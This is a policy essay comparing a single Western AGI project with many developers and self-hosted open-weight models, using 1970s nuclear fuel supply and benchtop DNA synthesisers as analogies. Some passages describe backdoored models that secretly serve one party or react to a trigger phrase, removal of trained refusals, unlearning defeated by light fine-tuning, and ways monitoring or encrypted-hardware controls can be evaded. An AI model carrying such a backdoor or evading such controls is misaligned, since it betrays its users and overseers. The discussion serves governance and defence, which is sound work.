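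*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging Western companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, the most extreme case of having few developers. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. The paper compares a single project with separate ones on racing, security and the concentration of power.

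A single project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining all the West's chips might give the project a long enough lead to slow down when the work became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own efforts, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

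It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer places to defend and better help from the government's security services, but spies would try harder to steal from it and might start earlier. Forethought thinks a single project would probably reduce the number of groups able to steal the weights, but might not stop China, which is one of the most capable and would have more reason to try.

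Forethought's main objection is that a single project would hold too much power. It could keep its best model to itself, whereas competing companies have a reason to sell theirs, because rivals will take their customers if they don't. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had trained the model to secretly serve one person. The project would also be closely tied to the US government, whereas separate companies can sometimes resist it, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it refused to let the Department of War use its models for surveillance.

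One of Forethought's suggestions for limiting this power resembles Harvey's and Cursor's in-house arrangements. The project would build the main model, and many companies could fine-tune it and compete to sell access. But Forethought warns that a rule like this works only as long as the project obeys it. A project with no competitors could abandon the rule because it wouldn't have to serve its customers to survive, as a company in a competitive market does.

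Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but says this is very uncertain. That seems about right. The analysis is two years old and compares one project with several, so it gives little support to the idea that dozens of frontier developers would be even better. Most of the benefits of competition should come from the first few rivals, because even with only a few, customers can already switch and experts outside each company can already examine its models. The tenth or twentieth frontier developer would add less of this protection and would still add its own risk of disaster.

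In-house AI can protect institutions from losing access to a model, which neither a single project nor a group of providers can do. If a court, a newspaper or an opposition party already has a good model's weights, nobody can take them away by changing a policy. The model will be less capable than the best closed models, but it may be good enough for some purposes. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct an attack by considerably stronger models, working through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

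### How independent is an in-house model?

In-house use spreads control over existing models much more than the power to make new ones. Thousands of organisations can decide how to use Kimi K3, but they didn't choose what it learned, and they can't produce its successor. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government could stop Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing new ones with a single decision.

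Most in-house users also depend on one company for chips, Nvidia, the world's largest AI chip maker. Hugging Face's investigation was a success for self-hosting, but the copy of GLM-5.2 it used was a compressed version from Nvidia, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it did rely on a Chinese developer for the weights and on Nvidia for the version it ran.

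The leading developers have more choice of chips. Google designs its own and has made deals to share them with Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). A hospital with 64 chips can't negotiate a deal like that. It could rent other companies' chips through the cloud, but it would then depend on the cloud company instead.

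This dependence is still less immediate than dependence on a provider. Moonshot and Nvidia can refuse to supply the next model or chip, but they can't take back the ones a hospital already has. The hospital would have months or years to find another supplier, though its model would fall further behind in the meantime.

Moonshot influences the hospital mainly through how it trained the model. If someone at Moonshot had trained Kimi to favour certain interests, or to behave differently when given a particular phrase, every organisation that downloaded it would have the same problem. Publishing weights lets outside researchers look for such tampering more thoroughly than they can with a closed model. But they have no reliable way to find it, and most organisations that download a model won't look.

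## Can organisations be independent of providers without losing oversight?

Organisations can be partly independent of providers and still be subject to some oversight. A developer can install a closed model on a customer's own machines and promise not to withdraw it without warning, while keeping the power to repair and eventually recall it. For models whose weights are already public, the available measures help careful organisations but give outsiders almost no way to stop a hostile organisation.

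The problem is older than AI. In the 1970s several governments doubted that they could rely on the United States for nuclear fuel, and some set out to make their own. Laboratories that used to order DNA from specialist companies can now print it on a benchtop machine, and those that do so mostly do it for convenience.

### When the United States stopped taking orders for nuclear fuel

Most reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in natural uranium. Power stations in the 1970s needed 2% to 3%, and a bomb needs more than 90%. A country that can enrich uranium for its power stations is therefore much closer to being able to make a bomb.

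In early 1974 the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment to others on a large scale. Its Atomic Energy Commission could supply power stations with a total capacity of about 320,000 megawatts. By the end of June it had contracts and requests for 364,000, according to a 1975 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. The commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June. In August it gave firm contracts to all 15 American requests still waiting and to 33 of the 78 foreign ones. For the other 45, it offered contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as fuel, and it then stopped taking new orders.

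A shortage caused the suspension, but customers could see that diplomacy affected who got fuel. The commission signed contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran during the suspension because President Nixon had promised them. It also departed from its rule of serving customers in order of application. Under that rule, Western Europe would have received only one of the 33 firm contracts it wanted. Nixon assured customers who held conditional contracts that they would get American fuel whatever the regulators decided.

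This did not satisfy Brazil, which had ordered its first nuclear power station from the American company Westinghouse. Brazilians concluded that the United States was unreliable and seemed to be deliberately delaying their nuclear programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reports their complaint that Washington would not firmly guarantee supply.

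In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy two more reactors from West Germany, along with plants to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, under international inspection. American officials pressed the Germans not to supply centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium most efficiently, so Brazil got an unproven technique instead. Partly because of this American pressure, Brazil began a parallel programme in 1978 that avoided inspection and aimed to develop its own enrichment, a nuclear submarine and nuclear explosives.

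The 1974 halt strengthened a wish for independence that many governments already had. Brazil bought German centrifuges in the early 1950s, but the United States had them seized before they arrived, and by 1971 a Brazilian ambassador was recommending a national enrichment capability. Europeans were also planning their own plants before the halt, through Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, and Eurodif, a French-led group. GAO lists those plans among the reasons few Europeans had wanted American contracts in the spring of 1974. That July, a British minister told Parliament that Britain needed no substitute for American fuel because it expected to rely mainly on the centrifuge project with the Dutch and Germans (Hansard, 1974). The US order that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 probably also strengthened an existing wish for independence.

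### Fuel banks, shared plants and sealed machines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps 90 tonnes of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, proposed this fuel bank in 2006 and offered $50 million towards it. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, the group hoped that countries interested in nuclear power would then see no need to enrich uranium themselves.

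A country can draw on the bank only if its supply has failed, it can't buy fuel anywhere else, and it is complying with a full inspection agreement. It must also pay to replace what it takes. According to Rauf (2015), some supplier countries also wanted a veto over who could receive uranium they had sold to the bank. The IAEA's staff objected because a country that feared its supplier would be unlikely to trust a reserve that the supplier could block.

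The IAEA says the bank has been operating since October 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country has asked for any of the fuel. That could mean the bank reassures people or that nobody needed it. It holds only enough to refuel about three reactors, while the ordinary market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) noted that proposals for guaranteed fuel had attracted little interest because most countries were happy with their suppliers.

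Shared ownership has a mixed record. Urenco is one of the world's leading uranium enrichment companies, and a treaty makes its three founding governments responsible for protecting its technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). They failed badly in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied its centrifuge designs. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya.

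Iran had tried part-ownership, taking over Sweden's 10% share of Eurodif in 1974 and lending the group $1 billion in return for a contract to receive enriched uranium, according to the Washington Institute. After the 1979 revolution, the arrangement broke down in a long dispute over money, and Iran never received any uranium from it. Russia later proposed that Iran give up enrichment and join a venture to enrich uranium in Russia, an offer discussed in the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, but Iran kept enriching its own uranium.

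Another remedy is to supply sealed centrifuges. The host country gets the enriched uranium but can't look inside the machines or learn to build them. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges this arrangement workable. Urenco's centrifuges already operate in France on roughly these terms.

Most countries kept buying fuel. Of the 30 with nuclear power in 2015, 17 had no enrichment plant on their soil, according to Rauf's list. Competition between suppliers probably contributed more to this than the fuel bank, which had not yet opened. Some countries had other reasons to enrich their own uranium. Wood and colleagues mention prestige, resentment of rules that favoured the existing nuclear powers, and the option of building a bomb later. Independence was also cheap, because even if a country paid three times the market price to enrich its own uranium, its nuclear electricity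 would cost less than 10% more.

Brazil eventually became independent of foreign suppliers while still accepting outside oversight. It kept its own enrichment technology, which no foreign supplier can take away. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina agreed to let each other and the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites.

It would be hard to do the same for AI, because inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they can weigh uranium. An inspector could confirm that a bank has Kimi K3 on its servers, but not that the bank has no second copy elsewhere. Stolen weights are also easier to use than stolen blueprints. Pakistan still had to build the machines and obtain uranium after it got Khan's blueprints, while a thief who copied Claude's weights could run the model the same day on rented chips and send it to anyone.

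On the other hand, AI customers have more reason to fear a sudden cut-off. A reactor usually holds enough fuel to run for a year or more, which gives a government time to find another supplier, whereas a provider can cut off a company's access to a hosted model immediately.

### DNA from a machine on the bench

When an organisation hosts an AI model itself, the provider can't monitor how it is used. Benchtop DNA synthesisers have a similar effect. Biologists have long ordered DNA online from companies, which can check who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from something dangerous before making it. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser makes the DNA itself, so the company never sees an order.

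Benchtop nucleic acid synthesisers were already increasingly common when the US government revised its screening guidance in 2023, according to the Federal Register (2023). The revised guidance recommends that manufacturers check who is buying a machine and build in a way for it to recognise dangerous sequences before printing them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* by ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* adds that laboratories should let only authorised staff use the machines, and that someone should keep records of what they print.

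In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal money for biological research. A year later a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement, which came on 5 November 2026, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

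Biosecurity experts quoted there welcomed the policy but found several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, so somebody could order shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories, but they don't have to.

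The policy also leaves out anyone who doesn't receive federal money. Congress would have to close that gap, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign companies, which may adopt American standards to keep American customers.

A DNA synthesiser that refuses to print a dangerous sequence resembles a model with trained refusals. But a person who removes a model's refusals can share the result with everyone, while a person who disables a synthesiser's check has only one unsafe machine, which still needs a supply of chemicals. Screening is also easier for DNA because companies can compare an order with the sequences of known viruses and toxins. No such list exists for questions to an AI model, and a vaccine researcher and a terrorist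 might ask the same question.

### What the AI arrangements give back

A provider can see and refuse requests, cut off users, and repair or recall a model. Each arrangement below restores some of these powers or gives customers less reason to avoid them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders gain | Does it restrain a hostile organisation? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in encrypted chips on the customer's premises | Lasting refusals, repairs and a slow recall | Yes, until someone breaks the hardware | Early |
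| Monitoring in the customer's own systems | Warnings about serious cases | Only if warnings go to someone outside | Schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI for their own models |
| Guaranteed access | Customers with less reason to leave | No | Mainly notice periods |
| Staged release of weights | Time to prepare | No, once the weights are public | GLM-5.3 |
| Tracing of modified models | Evidence after something goes wrong | Rarely | Mostly research |
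| Separate safety filters | Refusal of some harmful requests | No | Free filters such as Mistral's |
| Shared incident reports | Warnings about faults and attacks | No | Voluntary announcements by a few developers |

### A closed model in a locked box

Some AI chips can keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. A developer can send a hospital the encrypted weights, and the developer's server releases the key only after verifying that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The hospital can then use the model on its own premises without being able to copy it. The same protection can hide the hospital's requests from the developer.

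This arrangement is the closest AI equivalent of a sealed centrifuge. The hospital can't train away the model's refusals or, if the approved software includes a filter, run the model without it. The developer can withhold a new key until the hospital installs a repair, and can recall the model by refusing to renew the key at all.

A longer-lasting key makes the hospital more independent of the developer, but it also leaves the public exposed for longer if the model turns out to be dangerous. With a key that expires every day, the hospital depends on the developer almost as much as it would with a hosted API. If the chip instead renews a 90-day key every night, the hospital always has about three months to find an alternative, but the developer needs the same three months to recall a dangerous model.

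The greatest weakness is that the customer has the hardware. Researchers have broken into supposedly secure processors by tampering with the equipment around them, and a government could afford to try this on many chips. One success would give it the weights permanently. This arrangement is therefore much better suited to a bank that wants privacy than to a hostile state's army.

The same idea could apply to downloadable models, whose weights would run only after somebody authorised their use. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. The framework, published in November, is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

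### Alerts without the data

Anthropic and OpenAI have designed monitoring that raises an alert about serious misuse but leaves the records under the customer's control. An organisation that self-hosts an open-weight model has no provider to alert, but it could send alerts to a regulator or an industry-run centre.

Such a centre would have to handle a great many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 organisations each make a million requests a month, and their filters wrongly flag one harmless request in 100,000. The centre would receive 100,000 false alarms a month. If ten requests a month were dangerous and the filters caught them all, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

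A second automated check could look for patterns across several requests before reporting anything. If it dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms, 100 would remain, which a small team could investigate. But it would probably dismiss some of the dangerous requests too, especially if somebody had made only one. Organisations will accept outside alerts more readily if they are rare, so there is a trade-off between privacy and detection.

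A dishonest organisation could turn off the reporting. The centre might notice that the alerts had stopped if it knew the organisation was supposed to be sending them.

### A promise of continued access

A contract can give customers time to leave. OpenAI gave Cursor about 11 weeks' notice before it stopped supplying models, which is long enough for many companies to switch. But a contract with Anthropic could not have protected anyone from the US government's order in June.

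To protect against that, the government itself would have to make a promise, and Brazil's experience suggests that other countries may not believe it. A stronger guarantee might be modelled on the fuel bank. A neutral organisation could hold an encrypted copy of a model in another country and run it for customers who had lost access through no fault of their own. Customers would qualify under published rules, and the developer's government would have no veto.

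This would be harder to run than the fuel bank. Uranium keeps for many years, but a model becomes outdated in months, so the organisation would need new copies from a developer whose government might forbid the export. A theft would also be permanent. The chips that hold the copy would have to be ready for thousands of customers at once, but would normally sit idle.

The hardest problem is deciding when a cut-off is justified. If a model turns out to help people make viruses, its developer should recall it at once, and a guarantee that prevented this would be dangerous. In June the US government cited a security concern that Anthropic considered minor, and customers had no way to judge who was right. The fuel bank can rely on the findings of IAEA inspectors, but no organisation has comparable standing in AI.

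Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by guaranteeing only a certain level of service, rather than a particular model, and keeping an older version running whenever they withdrew a new one. Most customers would lose only a little capability. This is roughly what happened in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but customers would be less alarmed if they knew in advance that they would have a fallback.

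### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can let trusted organisations test a model before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green-zone models are safe enough to publish even if somebody removes their safeguards. Yellow-zone models need restrictions, such as a staged release or downloads only for approved users. The developer should not release a red-zone model unless a new evaluation changes the result.

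Developers are supposed to choose a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They should judge what a skilled team could make the model do after further training, since that team could publish its version for everyone else. An ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model might therefore be too dangerous in a published one, though better defences can make more abilities acceptable to publish.

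Z.ai did something like this in August, when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before it published the weights. The framework uses this release as its example. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay is evidence of adoption, but both the example and the praise come from organisations that wrote the framework.

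Two weeks is also very short. Z.ai's partners could test the model and perhaps fix some important software, but a hospital that takes a month to install an update would gain almost nothing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have made their restrictions permanent by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

The yellow zone's restrictions work only while the developer controls the model, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many become obsolete once the weights are public. A staged release that ends with publication therefore helps only if the delay makes the model or the world safer. Safeguards added during the delay may not last. The framework cites research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

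Tse and colleagues also leave loss of human control out of their framework, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That seems too relaxed. If a model proved uncontrollable, its developer could withdraw every hosted copy but none of the downloaded ones. The researchers say they will add the risk if the evidence changes, but by then the weights of many capable models will be public.

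### Deciding who may download what

Toh and Jain propose that regulators decide who can use each kind of model. Models for learning would be open to everyone. More capable models, for research and business, might require registration and some monitoring. Nobody outside the developer could download the most powerful models.

A regulator would give each system a level from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four would decide the tier:

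*T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_field, *T*_purpose and safety).

Taking the maximum stops a developer from getting a dangerous model into a lower tier by calling it educational. But it also raises the tier of many ordinary uses. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act on its own would tend towards the top tier even if its underlying model were quite weak. A company that lets an agent manage its stock orders overnight might then have to give up self-hosting.

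Systems for defence and critical infrastructure would also go in the top tier, where access must be revocable. Defence ministries are among the customers most afraid of being cut off, so the strictest rule would apply to the customers with the most reason to evade it. A ministry could do so by downloading a Chinese model or paying a domestic company to build one.

The system is still only a proposal, and it comes late because people have already downloaded models that would probably belong in the top tier, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect their system to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive, which is a reasonable aim if the governments of the leading open-weight developers take part.

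### Tracing, filters and shared reports

Researchers can sometimes trace a modified model to the original, or hide a mark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort. Tracing is therefore a weak way to catch criminals, but it would be more useful for finding honest organisations that share a problem. For example, if someone discovered a hidden instruction in Kimi K3, banks and their supervisors could use tracing to find products built on the model, including those whose sellers never mentioned Kimi.

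Separate filters also do little against criminals, but they can prevent accidents and stop people who don't know how to remove them. Like antivirus software, they become less effective unless companies update them as attackers find new tricks.

These measures are voluntary, but governments could copy the new DNA policy and require any organisation with a public contract or grant to filter its self-hosted models, keep logs and report serious incidents. This would cover universities and defence contractors whose training runs are far too small for any compute threshold. Like the DNA policy, it would not cover private companies that receive no public money.

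Of these measures, only shared reports give organisations something like a provider's view across many customers. For example, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models. A self-hosting company could learn from such reports too, but it is unlikely to admit its own failures if it expects a lawsuit or bad publicity. A reporting centre could offer confidentiality or lighter penalties in return for reports, but organisations that never look at their logs would still report nothing.

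### Each use of the cut-off can drive customers away

A provider can cut off only the customers it still has. GAO saw this problem in 1975, when it warned that the United States could lose its position as the main nuclear supplier and, with it, its influence over other countries' nuclear policies, including its ability to discourage the spread of weapons. According to a White House memo in the Ford Library, the country was already losing orders to Russia, France and Germany.

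By 1979 the United States was accepting orders again after five years without new contracts. But a document in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes discouraging progress towards restoring the country's position as a reliable supplier. Distrust was only part of the reason for the lost contracts, because some were for reactors that customers had cancelled or delayed.

If each use of the cut-off drives away a share *q* of the remaining customers, and nobody comes back, the share left after *k* uses is

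(1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at 2%, 82% of customers remain after ten uses, compared with 35% at 10%. These figures are only illustrative, and a provider could lose much of its protective value sooner if the customers most likely to misuse a model left first.

Some cut-offs frighten customers more than others. Anthropic bans millions of accounts, but the withdrawal of two models in June is what alarmed European politicians. An honest hospital doesn't expect to be banned for making weapons, but it can't predict a dispute between an American company and the American government. Providers can therefore keep banning people for misuse without giving most customers a reason to leave, as long as the rules are clear and appeals work. They would lose much more influence by cutting off a competitor or a whole continent.

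The dilemma remains for governments that want to use AI access as diplomatic leverage. A threat to withdraw a model is strongest when no alternative is nearly as good, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. The threat may still work against a customer that needs the very best model, but a customer with ordinary needs can switch to an alternative, which Brazil could not easily do in 1974.

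Some protections still work when customers leave a provider to run their own models. A person who gets instructions for making a virus from a self-hosted model may still need to order DNA, and a supplier that screens every order can catch them as easily as it would catch someone who used Claude. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against a natural pandemic too. These measures are slower and more expensive than banning an account.
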